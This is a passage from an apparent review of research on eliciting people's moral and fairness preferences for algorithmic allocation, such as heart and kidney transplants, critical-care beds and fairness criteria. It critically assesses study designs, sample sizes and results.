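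### Comparing policies for COVID-19 patients

Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, asked respondents to imagine working in a hospital in May 2020 with too few critical-care beds, and to compare allocation policies by their outcomes. The researchers randomly generated 25 policies, each of which ranked patients by age and days spent waiting, and used British data to simulate the results. For each pair of policies, respondents saw the life years saved, the overall survival rate, and the survival rate and chance of getting a bed in each of six age groups.

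The study mainly tested a way of choosing questions. Each respondent answered ten random questions and ten from an adaptive method, which picks each question to raise the utility it can guarantee her. Each set of answers led to a recommended policy, and she was then asked to choose between the two. Of the 193 respondents, 155 had a preference, and 94 of those chose the adaptive method's recommendation. This test is useful because respondents judge the results themselves, so nobody needs to know their true utility functions. But about four in ten of those with a preference chose the policy that came from random questions, and neither policy was necessarily a respondent's favourite of the 25.

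The respondents were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, about half of whom said they worked in healthcare. Only 6% were 50 or older, although the policies ranked patients by age. They spent an average of six and a half minutes on 21 comparisons, which is less than 20 seconds for each pair of policies, and each policy had 14 figures. They couldn't express concern about racial fairness, because the researchers lacked the data to simulate outcomes by race.

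Johnston and colleagues used simulated policies to ensure that every option was achievable. Questions that combine outcomes freely may lead someone to prefer a combination that no policy can produce. However, the recommendation can be no better than the best of 25 random policies. Zilberstein and colleagues instead first learn a utility function from hypothetical outcomes, then search for a policy that scores well on it.

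### Six objectives for heart transplants

With help from clinical experts, Zilberstein and colleagues chose six objectives for the US heart-transplant system. Respondents could weigh these objectives but not add their own.

| Objective | Scale | Average weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor heart | 5 to 22 years | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 50% to 100% | 0.28 | 0.20 |
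| Transplant within a year of joining the list | 40% to 100% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate for socio-economically disadvantaged patients | 20% to 80% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Transplant rate for biologically disadvantaged patients | 20% to 80% | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Average distance a heart travels | 0 to 1,000 miles | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Life years gained are the extra years a patient can expect to live with a transplant rather than staying on the list. Waiting-list survival counts only patients who do not receive a transplant. Patients count as socio-economically disadvantaged if they come from communities that score at least 80 on an index of economic distress, and as biologically disadvantaged if they have blood type O or antibodies that make many donors unsuitable.

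The interface showed two options side by side, with yearly totals and the difference between them. Respondents could choose A, B or "too close to call", and could add an explanation. In one example, option B gained 0.7 more life years per heart than option A and had 692 fewer deaths on the waiting list per year, but it also had 95 fewer transplants within a year of listing and 55 fewer transplants for socio-economically disadvantaged patients. With the average weights, B scores about 0.08 higher than A, almost entirely because fewer people die on the waiting list.

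Their hybrid algorithm chose the questions. It needed 39.8 per person on average, with a range from 17 to 74.

The weights depend on the range each scale covers. The weight of 0.37 for life years covers a range of 17 years, so one extra year per heart adds about 0.022 to the utility. The weight of 0.09 for socio-economically disadvantaged patients covers 60 percentage points, so each point adds 0.0015. One extra life year per heart therefore counts as much as about 15 points on those patients' transplant rate, or about four points of waiting-list survival. These trade-offs describe people's preferences better than the weights do, because widening a scale would raise its weight even if nobody's preferences had changed.

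Respondents also disagreed in ways the averages don't show. The weight on biologically disadvantaged patients has a standard deviation larger than its mean, so a few respondents must have cared about these patients far more than most did. Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the individual functions but note that other rules for combining them are possible.

### Who answered, and how well the weights predict their choices

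The weights come from 26 people in academic communities. Fourteen had doctorates, 16 were 35 or younger, and 15 lived in the north-eastern United States. Zilberstein and colleagues call them stakeholders but do not report whether any were patients or transplant doctors. The researchers note that the US has a similar number of large transplant centres, but this doesn't make the sample representative of those centres or of anyone else. Even with a random sample of this size, the margin of error on the weight of 0.37 would be about ±0.07.

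The researchers excluded another 22 people who quit the survey after an average of 8.3 questions. These participants may have been busy, but if some quit because they found the trade-offs confusing or objectionable, the weights represent only people who were comfortable with such questions.

To check the learned functions, the researchers asked each of the 26 people ten more random questions. The functions predicted 75.8% of the answers exactly, if a "too close to call" answer counts as a wrong prediction unless the function gave both options exactly the same utility. Among answers that expressed a strict preference, accuracy was 80.0%, while guessing would get about half right. Forgiving wrong predictions when the two options' utilities were within 0.1 of each other raises accuracy to 93.6%. That allowance is generous, because under the average weights, the utilities of the current US policy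 and the one the researchers eventually built differ by only 0.13.

A linear function might miss things that people can put into words, such as a minimum survival rate that they would never go below. Zilberstein and colleagues therefore gave three language models (GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-6 Luna and Mistral 7B) the answers and explanations of the 13 people who had written any, and asked the models to predict the same people's validation answers:

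| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear function alone | 82.3% |
| Language model alone | 64.6% to 73.1% |
| Language model that also sees the linear function | 72.3% to 79.2% |
| Linear function for clear cases, language model for close ones | 74.6% to 77.7% |

None of the models did better than the linear function. The last method differs from the linear function only in close cases, so its lower score means the models made those predictions worse. The best model was only about four answers behind out of 130, though, and at least two of the three models were small. The test gives no sign that the explanations contained something the linear function had missed, but it is too small to rule that out.

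### From weights to a policy

The current US policy sorts patients into 68 priority tiers by urgency, blood match and distance, then ranks them by waiting time within each tier. Zilberstein and colleagues compared it with a greedy policy, which gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most life years, and with their own policy, which maximises the average utility function. They used a method from *Learning Potentials for Dynamic Matching and Application to Heart Transplantation* (2026). A program uses the full record of donors and patients from past months to calculate the allocation with the highest utility. A neural network then learns to imitate those choices without data on future donors and patients. They trained it on data from January to March 2019 and simulated all the policies on data from April to December.

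The competitive ratio is a policy's utility divided by the utility of the best allocation in hindsight. In computer science it usually refers to the worst case, but here it describes average results over the simulated months.

| Result | Current policy | Greedy | Optimised | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year waiting-list survival | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
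| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, socio-economically disadvantaged | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, biologically disadvantaged | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Utility | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Competitive ratio | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The ratio of 0.66 depends on where the scales start, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the current policy achieves two-thirds of what is possible. Waiting-list survival, for example, adds no utility until it exceeds 50%. If every scale started at zero, and each life year, percentage point and mile counted for as much as before, the three ratios would be about 0.84, 0.96 and 0.97. The order of the policies and the differences in utility between them would stay the same.

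The comparison also favours the optimised policy, which was built to maximise the utility function used to measure success, while the 68 tiers were not designed to do well on these weights. The ratio of 0.95 shows that the optimiser works, but not that the weights are right. The results on individual objectives are better evidence against the current policy, because the optimised policy does better on all of them except distance. Anyone who cares little about distance should therefore prefer it, whatever their other weights.

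Most of the improvement doesn't require elicitation. The greedy policy, which uses no elicited weights, raises utility by 0.122 over the current policy, about 92% of the optimised policy's gain of 0.133. *Policy Optimization for Dynamic Heart Transplant Allocation* (Anagnostides, Sollie and colleagues, 2025) had already found the current policy "considerably inferior" to the greedy one. The two studies share several authors, so the later result is not an independent confirmation.

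About nine-tenths of the optimised policy's gain over the current one comes from predicted life years. Nobody can observe how long a patient would have lived with a heart that went to someone else, so Zilberstein and colleagues estimate it with statistical models fitted to records from 1987 to 2022, which include the test months. A policy that selects patients with high predictions will tend to pick some whose benefit the models overestimate. The current policy doesn't choose patients by these predictions, so the true gap between the policies may be smaller than the predicted one, 4.53 versus 10.10 years. Transplant centres can also refuse a heart, which Anagnostides and colleagues describe as a critical factor that researchers often leave out.

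Waiting-list survival had the second-largest weight, 0.28, but it made almost no difference to the comparison because the simulated policies differ in survival by at most 0.3 points. Respondents had answered questions such as the one above, where survival differed by nearly 14 points. This is a drawback of using hypothetical outcomes, since people may put much of their effort into a trade-off that no available policy presents.

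The optimised policy does worse than the current one on distance. Each heart travels 731 miles on average instead of 610, an increase of 20%. Under the average weights, the extra miles are only as bad as losing about a fifth of a life year per heart. But a heart survives for less than four hours outside the body, and a longer journey raises the risk of losing it or of the transplant failing. Surgeons and the people who organise the flights might give distance more weight than academics do. The best allocation in hindsight averages only 322 miles per heart, because it is chosen with knowledge of when closer matches will appear.

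The elicited weights had their clearest effect on disadvantaged patients. The greedy policy reduces the transplant rate of biologically disadvantaged patients from 58.5% to 56.2%, while the optimised policy raises it to 59.5%. The optimised policy also raises the rate for socio-economically disadvantaged patients to 66.2%, which is 5.4 points higher than under the greedy policy. However, it yields about 0.1 fewer life years per heart and lowers the share of patients who get a transplant within a year by 0.3 points. A patient from a poor community might consider the change in transplant rates the most important difference between the policies, but the competitive ratio rises only from 0.92 to 0.95 because respondents gave the two disadvantaged groups weights of just 0.09 and 0.10.

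It is less clear that achieving this required asking each person 40 careful questions. Zilberstein and colleagues did not test other weights, such as equal ones, and any moderate weight on the two groups might have had a similar effect. In the kidney study, changing the weights made little difference as long as their order stayed the same, although that study used the weights only to break ties.

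The results also don't show whether the optimised policy is fair by any of the usual criteria. Its objectives include disadvantaged patients' transplant rates but not the gap between those rates and other patients' rates, so a policy could raise both while widening the gap. Readers can't check demographic parity, for instance, because the study doesn't report the rates for patients who are not disadvantaged.

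## Repeated surveys and interviews: how stable and complete stated preferences are

Surveys of moral preferences usually question each person once, and designers then treat the answers as fixed. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether people's answers stay the same over time. They asked online workers which of two fictional patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, six of which were repeated in every session. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their attributes to make the repeated pairs less likely to be recognised.

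They ran two such studies and analysed the participants who had answered at least half of the 600 questions (19 of 30 in the first study and 52 of 82 in the second). They measured stability as the share of times a person gave their more frequent answer to a pair, so it can't fall below 50%. Stability was about 99% for pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, and between 86% and 88% for the three hard pairs in the larger study. Only five of the 52 people never changed their answer to any of the six pairs.

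The stability score makes people look steadier than a simple retest would. Someone who gives her usual answer 86% of the time would give different answers on two occasions about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with more people and eight attributes per patient. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks, and 132 completed all five. The sessions were about two days apart. People departed from their usual answer in 6% to 20% of cases, depending on the pair, and did so more often when many attributes conflicted. The dropouts may have been less consistent than the people who stayed. Participants in both projects were making imaginary decisions, and transplant doctors or kidney patients might be more or less stable.

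A machine doesn't store single answers, though. It fits a model to them, and Boerstler and colleagues checked how much that model depends on the day. They trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, one type of model (a random forest) gave these results:

| Models compared | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| One person, different sessions | 79.6% |
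| Different people | 73.4% |
| A simulated person who always follows the same rule, different sessions | 88.6% |

The simulated person is perfectly consistent, so the 11-point shortfall comes from fitting each model to a small number of answers. Real people fall another nine points short, probably because they are inconsistent. The six-point gap between comparing models of the same person and comparing models of different people understates how much people differ, because the researchers trained the models of different people on all of their sessions, which makes those models less noisy than the ones based on a single day.

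### Why the most useful questions get the least reliable answers

The best predictor of instability was how close the two patients' scores were on the person's own estimated weights. Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes, since people took longer when they departed from their usual answer to a hard pair (11 to 14 seconds on average) than when they kept to it (nine or ten). Accidental choices don't explain them either. In the larger study, people were asked to confirm each choice in a window, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases.

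The logistic choice model predicts this pattern because it assumes people's answers become more random as the difference in utility shrinks. This makes efficient elicitation harder, because a machine that keeps halving the range of possible weights closes in on the medic's true weight, and its questions all become close calls for her. Boerstler and colleagues point out that difficult choices are the most informative about where a person's preference switches, but are also the ones people are least likely to repeat.

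Asking again on other days would help. If the medic gives her usual answer 86% of the time and her errors on different days are independent, the majority of three answers will match her usual answer about 95% of the time. This triples the number of questions, and the theoretical minimums for how many questions a machine must ask don't count the repeats.

### Telling a change of mind from an error

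Repeating a question only helps if the person's underlying preference stays the same. Suppose that in ten sessions the medic picks patient A seven times and patient B three times. Her stability is 70% regardless of the order of her answers. Scattered Bs look like errors, but if the Bs are her last three answers, she may have changed her mind, because three Bs placed at random would all come last only one time in 120.

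Researchers can also compare how often people's answers to repeated questions change within a session and across sessions. Random error appears in both, while a lasting change of mind should appear mainly across sessions and become more likely over time. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues found that models of the same person agreed less when the sessions were further apart. The correlation was weak (−0.12), so elapsed time accounts for little of the disagreement.

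The machine should treat noise and a change of mind differently. In the triage example, the medic should prefer plan A to plan B if her weight on lives is above about 0.57. Suppose her early answers suggest a weight of 0.8 and her later ones 0.4. If the difference is noise, the machine should average all her answers, which gives 0.6, and choose A. If she has changed her mind, the average matches neither her old view nor her new one, so the machine should use 0.4 and choose B.

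Even a steady trend in people's answers can have more than one explanation. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues found that about half of their participants, 196 people, tended to rely on fewer attributes as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case a machine should give more weight to their later answers, or they may have been tired, in which case the earlier answers are better. Their choices alone don't show which explanation is right, and the researchers conclude that elicitation has to collect reasons as well.

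To measure how much instability harms prediction, they also compared 153 people whose answers and models were both unstable with 147 people whose answers and models were both stable. Neural networks trained separately on each person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. The difference was 5 points for GPT-2, a small language model that they trained on everyone's answers together, but GPT-2 did worse than the personal models for all groups. For the unstable group, the personal models' error rate also rose with time since training in three of four tests.

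Part of this error is unavoidable. If someone departs from her usual answer 20% of the time at random, no model can predict more than 80% of her answers, even with exactly the right weights. Low accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the machine has her weights wrong. Judging alignment by agreement with a single set of answers also penalizes a machine for not reproducing her mistakes.

An answer can also change without an error or a change of mind. Suppose the medic wants two units to get equal shares of care, and a survey keeps showing her two soldiers with identical wounds, one from each unit. She alternates between them. Her stability is 50%, the lowest possible score, although she is following a fixed rule. Her rule depends on who was treated last time, which the survey leaves out.

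Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, call priorities like hers inseparable, because what they imply for one case depends on what happens in others. They show that the most strongly inseparable priorities don't affect people's answers to single comparisons at all. Weaker ones do, but interpreting those answers with a standard method can give the wrong result. Their examples include proportionality, egalitarianism and equal treatment, so the usual way of asking people about their preferences works worst when those preferences concern fairness. Comparing whole policies, as Johnston and colleagues did for critical-care beds, avoids this problem as long as each policy's summary shows the relevant pattern.

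### What people do when they explain their choices

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*) interviewed 20 members of the American public, who imagined advising a hospital committee on how to allocate kidneys. Each participant said which attributes should count, then talked through three choices, two of which were hard pairs from the repeated surveys.

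In one pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life and had a dependent, while patient B would gain 20 years and had none. Twelve people chose A, one because A had waited longer and another because 10 years could be the difference between leaving behind a child and leaving behind a young adult. These two gave the same answer, but their reasons would lead them to different choices if A had waited less time or if the dependent were an elderly parent.

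Half of the participants treated some attribute in a way that a single weight can't represent. Several counted dependents only as "some" or "none", whereas a linear function has to add as much for the second dependent as for the first. One of these participants explained that losing a parent was so terrible for a child that they didn't want to weigh one child against two. Others ignored time on the waiting list until it reached about five years, because they had heard that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Some cared about dependents only if the dependents, or the patient, were young.

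A designer who knows about these rules can accommodate them without giving up on utility functions. She can replace the number of dependents with a yes-or-no feature, or add a feature for "young patient with dependents". But one participant described a rule that no utility function can express, linear or otherwise. They compared the patients' expected years of life first and looked at dependents only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means within four years, and there are three patients (the figures are invented):

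| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 0 |
| Y | 17 | 1 |
| Z | 14 | 2 |

X and Y are close, so Y wins on dependents. Y and Z are also close, so Z wins. X and Z are six years apart, so X wins. No utility function can represent these choices, because it would have to score Y above X, Z above Y and X above Z. One person's preferences can therefore form the same kind of circle that majority voting produced among three medics.

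The machine's designer then has to decide whether the circle is part of what the person wants or a side effect of a shortcut. She could show the participant all three patients and ask. Four of the 20 participants did change their minds during the interview about something they had said earlier. One had called working hours irrelevant, then used them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six said they lacked confidence in their judgments, some because they wanted to know more about the patients.

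The interviews can't show how common these rules are, since they covered only 20 participants and three choices each. People may also misdescribe how they decide. Still, thresholds and interactions came up often enough to cast doubt on a simple weighted sum as a description of moral reasoning.

### Models built from rules of thumb

One participant worried that machines "don't have my thought process". Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, try to meet this concern with a model in two stages. The first stage edits each attribute, and the second combines the edited values into a choice:

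P(A) = σ( [h1(A1) + ... + hd(Ad)] − [h1(B1) + ... + hd(Bd)] )

A1 is patient A's value on the first attribute, and σ is the logistic function. Each h can be any curve that only rises or only falls, whereas in a linear model it would be a straight line. The method learns the curve's shape from the person's choices. A flat curve means the person ignores the attribute. A curve with a single step represents a threshold, and one that levels off means each extra unit counts for less. The model can also use different curves depending on the value of another attribute, so years of life, for example, might count differently for patients with dependents.

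If every curve is a single step of the same height, the second stage just counts the points in each patient's favour, as some interviewees did in hard cases. Cousins and colleagues also prove that models of this form follow from a few general conditions on choices, for example that swapping the order of the patients must not affect the result.

They tested the method on data from 55 people in the repeated surveys and on five simulated people whom they had programmed to follow rules of thumb from the interviews. The table gives the average share of new choices that each kind of model predicted correctly:

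| Model | First study, 15 people | Second study, 40 people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (linear) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |

For simulated people who follow such rules, the new model beats the linear one by four points. For real people, the gain is zero in one study and one point in the other, far less than the variation between participants. Real people may still use rules of thumb, because in most randomly generated pairs a rule of thumb and a weighted sum pick the same patient. Choosing between the two models requires pairs on which they disagree. Any model would also make some errors, because people don't always give the same answer when asked again.

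The better argument for the two-stage model is that people can inspect it. For one real participant, the curves indicated that a first dependent mattered much more than a second, and that years of life mattered only if the patient had no dependents. The model predicted 78% of this person's choices, compared with 76% for the linear model. That difference is too small to confirm that the person reasons this way, but the machine could display the curves so that the person can say whether they are right.

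The interviews also show that the two-stage model can't reproduce the circular preferences among X, Y and Z, because it still gives each patient a total score. Its editing rules apply to one patient at a time, while the rule about close cases depends on the difference between two patients.

### Indecision as an answer

Most surveys force people to choose. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, gave 15 kidney choices to two groups, one of which could also answer "flip a coin". People in that group used the option for 30% of their answers. For each question, the researchers identified the patient who got more votes and added up the results:

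| Group | Majority patient | Minority patient | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced to choose, 60 people | 751 | 149 | not offered |
| Could flip a coin, 62 people | 581 | 74 | 275 |

The majority patient got 83% of the votes when people were forced to choose. If people flip a coin only when they see no difference between the patients, dividing the coin flips equally should give about the same figure, but it gives 77%. Discarding the coin flips gives 89%. McElfresh and colleagues rejected both interpretations statistically. If the two groups had similar views, the undecided answers would have to split about 71 to 29 in favour of the majority patient to match the forced votes. Many of the undecided people were therefore leaning towards one patient but still preferred to leave the decision to chance.

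McElfresh and colleagues formally model several possible reasons for indecision, each with a threshold λ. A person may be undecided because the difference between the two options' utilities is smaller than λ. She may find both options too bad to choose, or too good to give up. She may also be conflicted because neither option is better by at least λ on every attribute. Psychologists have also found that some people don't want to "play god" and would like someone or something else to take responsibility.

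A machine should respond differently depending on the reason. If the medic sees no difference between two soldiers, it can pick either, ideally at random. If she is torn because one would gain more and the other has waited longer, picking at random may be the last thing she wants, and a delegate might do better to return the case to her. Researchers have also offered the coin flip to language models, as Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) did in *Who Gets the Kidney?*

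Recording indecision can also make elicitation faster. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, machines needed considerably fewer questions when people could say they were undecided, even without saying why. An "undecided" answer can show that a person is close to the tipping point, whereas a forced answer shows only which side she is on. When simulated people had to choose and settled their conflicts in ways that didn't match the machine's assumptions, it learned some things much less accurately. The simulations included no real people, who might say "undecided" simply to get through the survey.

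Forced choices can turn a near tie into a strict rule about who gets a kidney. When patient A had ten years and a dependent and patient B had 20 years and none, 52.9% of all answers in the repeated survey favoured A, and individuals often switched. A machine that always follows the majority would give the kidney to A every time, because of a margin that might reverse the following week. Tossing a coin would reflect the respondents' views about as well and give both patients a chance. Boerstler and colleagues note that the choice matters to the patients even if the person deciding is indifferent.

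### Whether preferences are the right target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that better surveys can't remove every difficulty if preferences are the wrong thing to measure. A ranking of options, they say, doesn't capture the meaning of the values behind it, since two people can choose patient A for unrelated reasons. They also think some values may have no common scale. If so, a person who can't rank two options isn't making a mistake, and a utility function that ranks them attributes to her a judgment she doesn't hold.

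Their third argument bears most directly on fairness. Expected utility theory requires preferences to be consistent but does not specify which preferences are acceptable. The medic who favours her own unit can be perfectly consistent, so eliciting more of her preferences will never reveal a problem.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align a machine with standards suited to its social role, which everyone with a stake in its decisions should negotiate. For a triage machine, these might resemble the standards of a good triage officer, who treats people according to need and likely benefit, ignores their unit, and says when a case is too close to call. The medic's preferences would still matter within those limits, for example in how much risk to accept on a flight, but the machine should refuse to favour her unit even if she wanted it to.

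Standards still have to be interpreted. "Need and likely benefit" doesn't settle what to do when the soldier in greater need would benefit less, so someone has to decide how to weigh the two. A negotiation among medics, soldiers and commanders also has to combine conflicting views, which raises the problems of aggregation again. And people have preferences about standards too. Freedman and colleagues asked respondents and learned that most rejected race as a criterion. Preferences may therefore be a poor final target but still be necessary evidence about which standards to adopt.

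Defenders of elicitation can also reply that the argument applies mainly to quick, unexplained choices. If people reflect and give reasons while the machine learns from them, their answers should come closer to their values. The interviews offer some support for this, since several people changed their views as they explained them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues also recommend asking people to describe the concepts behind their choices.

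*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, which builds reflection into the elicitation. A language model shows a person examples of a machine's behaviour, asks her to criticise them, and helps her work out what she wants. A second language model then reads the conversation and uses it to judge new behaviour on her behalf. No one has to choose a list of features or a form of utility function in advance, so she can state a threshold or an exception in her own words.

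They tested the system in two studies with 30 participants in total, one on what counts as respectful behaviour and the other on moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. The system predicted people's judgments 9% to 12% more accurately than a similar system without the reflective dialogue, and it needed fewer examples than standard supervised learning. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and higher accuracy doesn't show that people would stand by their answers a week later. Testing that would take repeated sessions like those in the kidney surveys.

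Reflection also does less for affected people than a negotiated standard would. A medic who talks through her reasons may notice that she favours her own unit and decide to stop, or she may instead conclude that loyalty is one of her deepest values. The system would then learn her preference for her own unit more accurately.

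## Surveys on fairness: which criteria people choose for algorithmic decisions

A fairness criterion set from outside the team could stop the triage machine from favouring the medic's unit, however well it had learned her loyalties. But somebody has to choose the criterion, and because the common ones conflict, that choice affects who bears the machine's errors. Some researchers ask the public which of two algorithms discriminates more, or have people rate particular decisions and criteria. A more mathematical approach uses a series of comparisons to estimate how much accuracy a person would give up to narrow a gap between groups.

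### Choosing between two algorithms

In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) showed online workers the race, gender and actual outcomes of ten fictional people, along with two algorithms' predictions for them. The workers had to say which algorithm was more discriminatory and explain why. The predictions were about reoffending in one scenario and skin cancer in the other, with 100 workers in each.

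Suppose that three of five men and one of five women reoffended, and that both algorithms make two mistakes (the figures are invented):

| Algorithm | Men flagged | Women flagged | Mistakes about men | Mistakes about women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Y | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Someone who wants demographic parity will say that Y discriminates more, and someone who wants equal accuracy will say X. But someone who compares the shares of reoffenders missed will also say Y, because Y misses the only woman who reoffended and none of the men, so one answer can't identify a criterion. Srivastava and colleagues used a program that started with equal probabilities for four criteria, updated them after each answer, and chose the next pair of algorithms to distinguish between the criteria that were still plausible. In simulations, it needed about 20 questions, while choosing questions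 at random took at least 600.

Demographic parity was by far the best match for the workers' choices. The program gave it a probability above 80% for 80 of the 100 workers in the crime scenario and 73 in the cancer scenario, and no other criterion matched more than four people in either. The researchers had predicted that people would favor equal error rates for crime and equal accuracy for medicine.

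Demographic parity is also the easiest of the four criteria to apply, because people can count the flags without considering actual outcomes. To check whether this affected people's choices, the researchers gave another 20 people per scenario a version that calculated all four measures for them. Parity still matched the choices of 17 people in the crime scenario, but only nine in the cancer scenario. The two algorithms in each question were equally accurate, so nobody had to give up accuracy for parity.

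A separate survey did include that trade-off. People chose between three algorithms:

| Overall accuracy | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 89% | 99% |
| 91% | 90% | 92% |
| 86% | 86% | 86% |

People put more weight on overall accuracy when the algorithm predicted skin cancer rather than flu symptoms, or helped to set jail time rather than bail. However, of the three algorithms they chose from, the perfectly equal one is the worst for women as well as for men. Someone who cared only about women would choose the middle one and rank the equal one last, so rejecting the equal one doesn't show indifference to women.

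### Rating decisions and criteria

In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2018) asked people how fairly a loan officer with $50,000 to lend would be dividing it between two applicants who each want the full amount. Respondents saw how likely each applicant was to repay and rated three options from 1 (not fair at all) to 9 (completely fair): giving everything to the applicant more likely to repay, splitting the money equally, or splitting it in proportion to the repayment rates. With rates of 70% and 40%, the proportional split is about $31,800 and $18,200.

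In the first study, 200 people rated the proportional split fairer than the equal one at every pair of repayment rates. They also rated it fairer than giving everything to the better applicant when the rates were 55% and 50% or 70% and 40%, but not when the rates were further apart. They did not see giving everything to the better applicant as fairer than the proportional split, even though it is more profitable. If a repayment rate is the chance of getting all the money back, a bank with applicants at 90% and 10% can expect $45,000 from lending everything to the better one and $41,000 from the proportional split.

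The proportional split satisfies all three fairness definitions that Saxena and colleagues wanted to compare, including "never favour a worse applicant over a better one". People may have preferred it because they support dividing money by merit, or just because it was the middle option. A proportional split is also impossible when the medic has only one helicopter seat to give.

The second study, with 1,800 people, added the applicants' race. The proportional split remained the favourite overall, but race affected the ratings of the other two. When the gap in repayment rates was large, respondents rated giving everything to the applicant with the higher rate as fairer than an equal split only if that applicant was black. Saxena and colleagues interpret this as some support among respondents for affirmative action. All three definitions treat race as irrelevant once the repayment rates are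 known.

Ratings like these don't include people's reasons. Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) collected reasons in 90-minute interviews for *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*. The interviews were about a tool that estimates the risk to a child after a call to an abuse hotline. They interviewed only 12 people, eight social-work students, five of whom had worked in the field, and four parents, recruited through social media and parent groups. Participants said whether a fair algorithm should meet a criterion for each of five attributes, such as the child's age and the family's race.

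Participants supported equal error rates in 67% of answers, demographic parity in 43%, and ignoring the attribute, such as sex or age, in 42%. Seven of the 12 participants wanted parity between girls and boys, but only three wanted it between age groups, because most thought younger children were at greater risk. Several who favored equal error rates opposed achieving them by making the tool less accurate for the group it served best. Others wanted the tool to be most accurate for the children in most danger, even if error rates then differed between groups.

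The 12 participants also compared 14 pairs of cases. They all agreed on only one pair, in which one allegation was more serious than the other. When two cases differed only in the child's age, six people would have put the younger child first and five would have treated the cases alike. Individual fairness requires deciding which cases count as similar, and agreement on a group criterion doesn't settle that.

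### Inferring the trade-off from comparisons

A designer who builds fairness into a utility function needs more than the name of a criterion. She needs a weight. Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, propose a way to find it by asking a person which of two classifiers she prefers. With two groups and a yes-or-no prediction, they assume that she judges a classifier by a cost:

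cost = (1 − λ)·(a1·F + a2·M) + λ·(b1·|F1 − F2| + b2·|M1 − M2|)

F is the false-positive rate, and M is the share of reoffenders the classifier misses. F1 and M1 are the rates for group 1, and F2 and M2 are the rates for group 2. The a's are her weights on the two kinds of error, and the b's are her weights on the two gaps between groups. λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and equality, from 0, where she ignores the gaps, to 1, where she considers only the gaps. She can't state the weights or λ, so the method recovers them in three stages.

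It starts with the a's, using classifiers that treat both groups identically, so the gaps are zero. The rest is linear, so her answers can halve the range of possible weights, as happened with the medic's weight on lives.

The b's are harder to find because the formula uses absolute values. A gap adds the same penalty whichever group it favours, so the penalty is not linear. Hiranandani and colleagues get around this by using a classifier that flags everyone in group 2. Its false-positive rate for that group is 100% and its miss rate is zero, so group 1 can't have a higher false-positive rate or a lower miss rate. This fixes the direction of both gaps, which makes the penalty linear again. The person's answers now reflect both errors and gaps, but the a's are already known, so the method can subtract their effect. A second round, with a classifier that flags nobody in group 2, supplies the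 missing equation.

Only λ remains to be found. Suppose one classifier has a weighted error of 0.20 and a weighted gap of 0.15, and another has 0.25 and 0.05. Their costs are 0.20 − 0.05λ and 0.25 − 0.20λ, so she should prefer the more equal one if λ is above 1/3. If she does, the next question can test whether λ is above 2/3. The published procedure halves the range in the same way, but in its questions one group's predictions are made by coin flip so that the direction of the gaps is again known.

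The method assumes a lot about the person. She must have a stable cost function of this form, make mistakes only when two classifiers are nearly equal in cost, and care only about error rates, regardless of which members of each group the errors affect. The formula cannot express demographic parity, because two groups with different base rates can have identical error rates and still receive very different shares of flags. It also cannot represent someone who minds a gap less when it favours a disadvantaged group, as some of Cheng and colleagues' participants did. The proof requires λ to be strictly between 0 and 1, which excludes people who give gaps no weight.

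A respondent would have to answer more than 500 questions for two groups, according to the researchers' formula at the precision they used in their tests. Those tests used simulated respondents, whose preferences the method recovered closely. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020) describes a small trial of a simpler version with ten real people. For nine of them, the learned weights predicted more than 85% of 15 further choices. But those weights covered only correct positive and negative predictions, with no term for groups, so the trial didn't test whether people can answer questions about fairness this way.

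### Surveys from 2026

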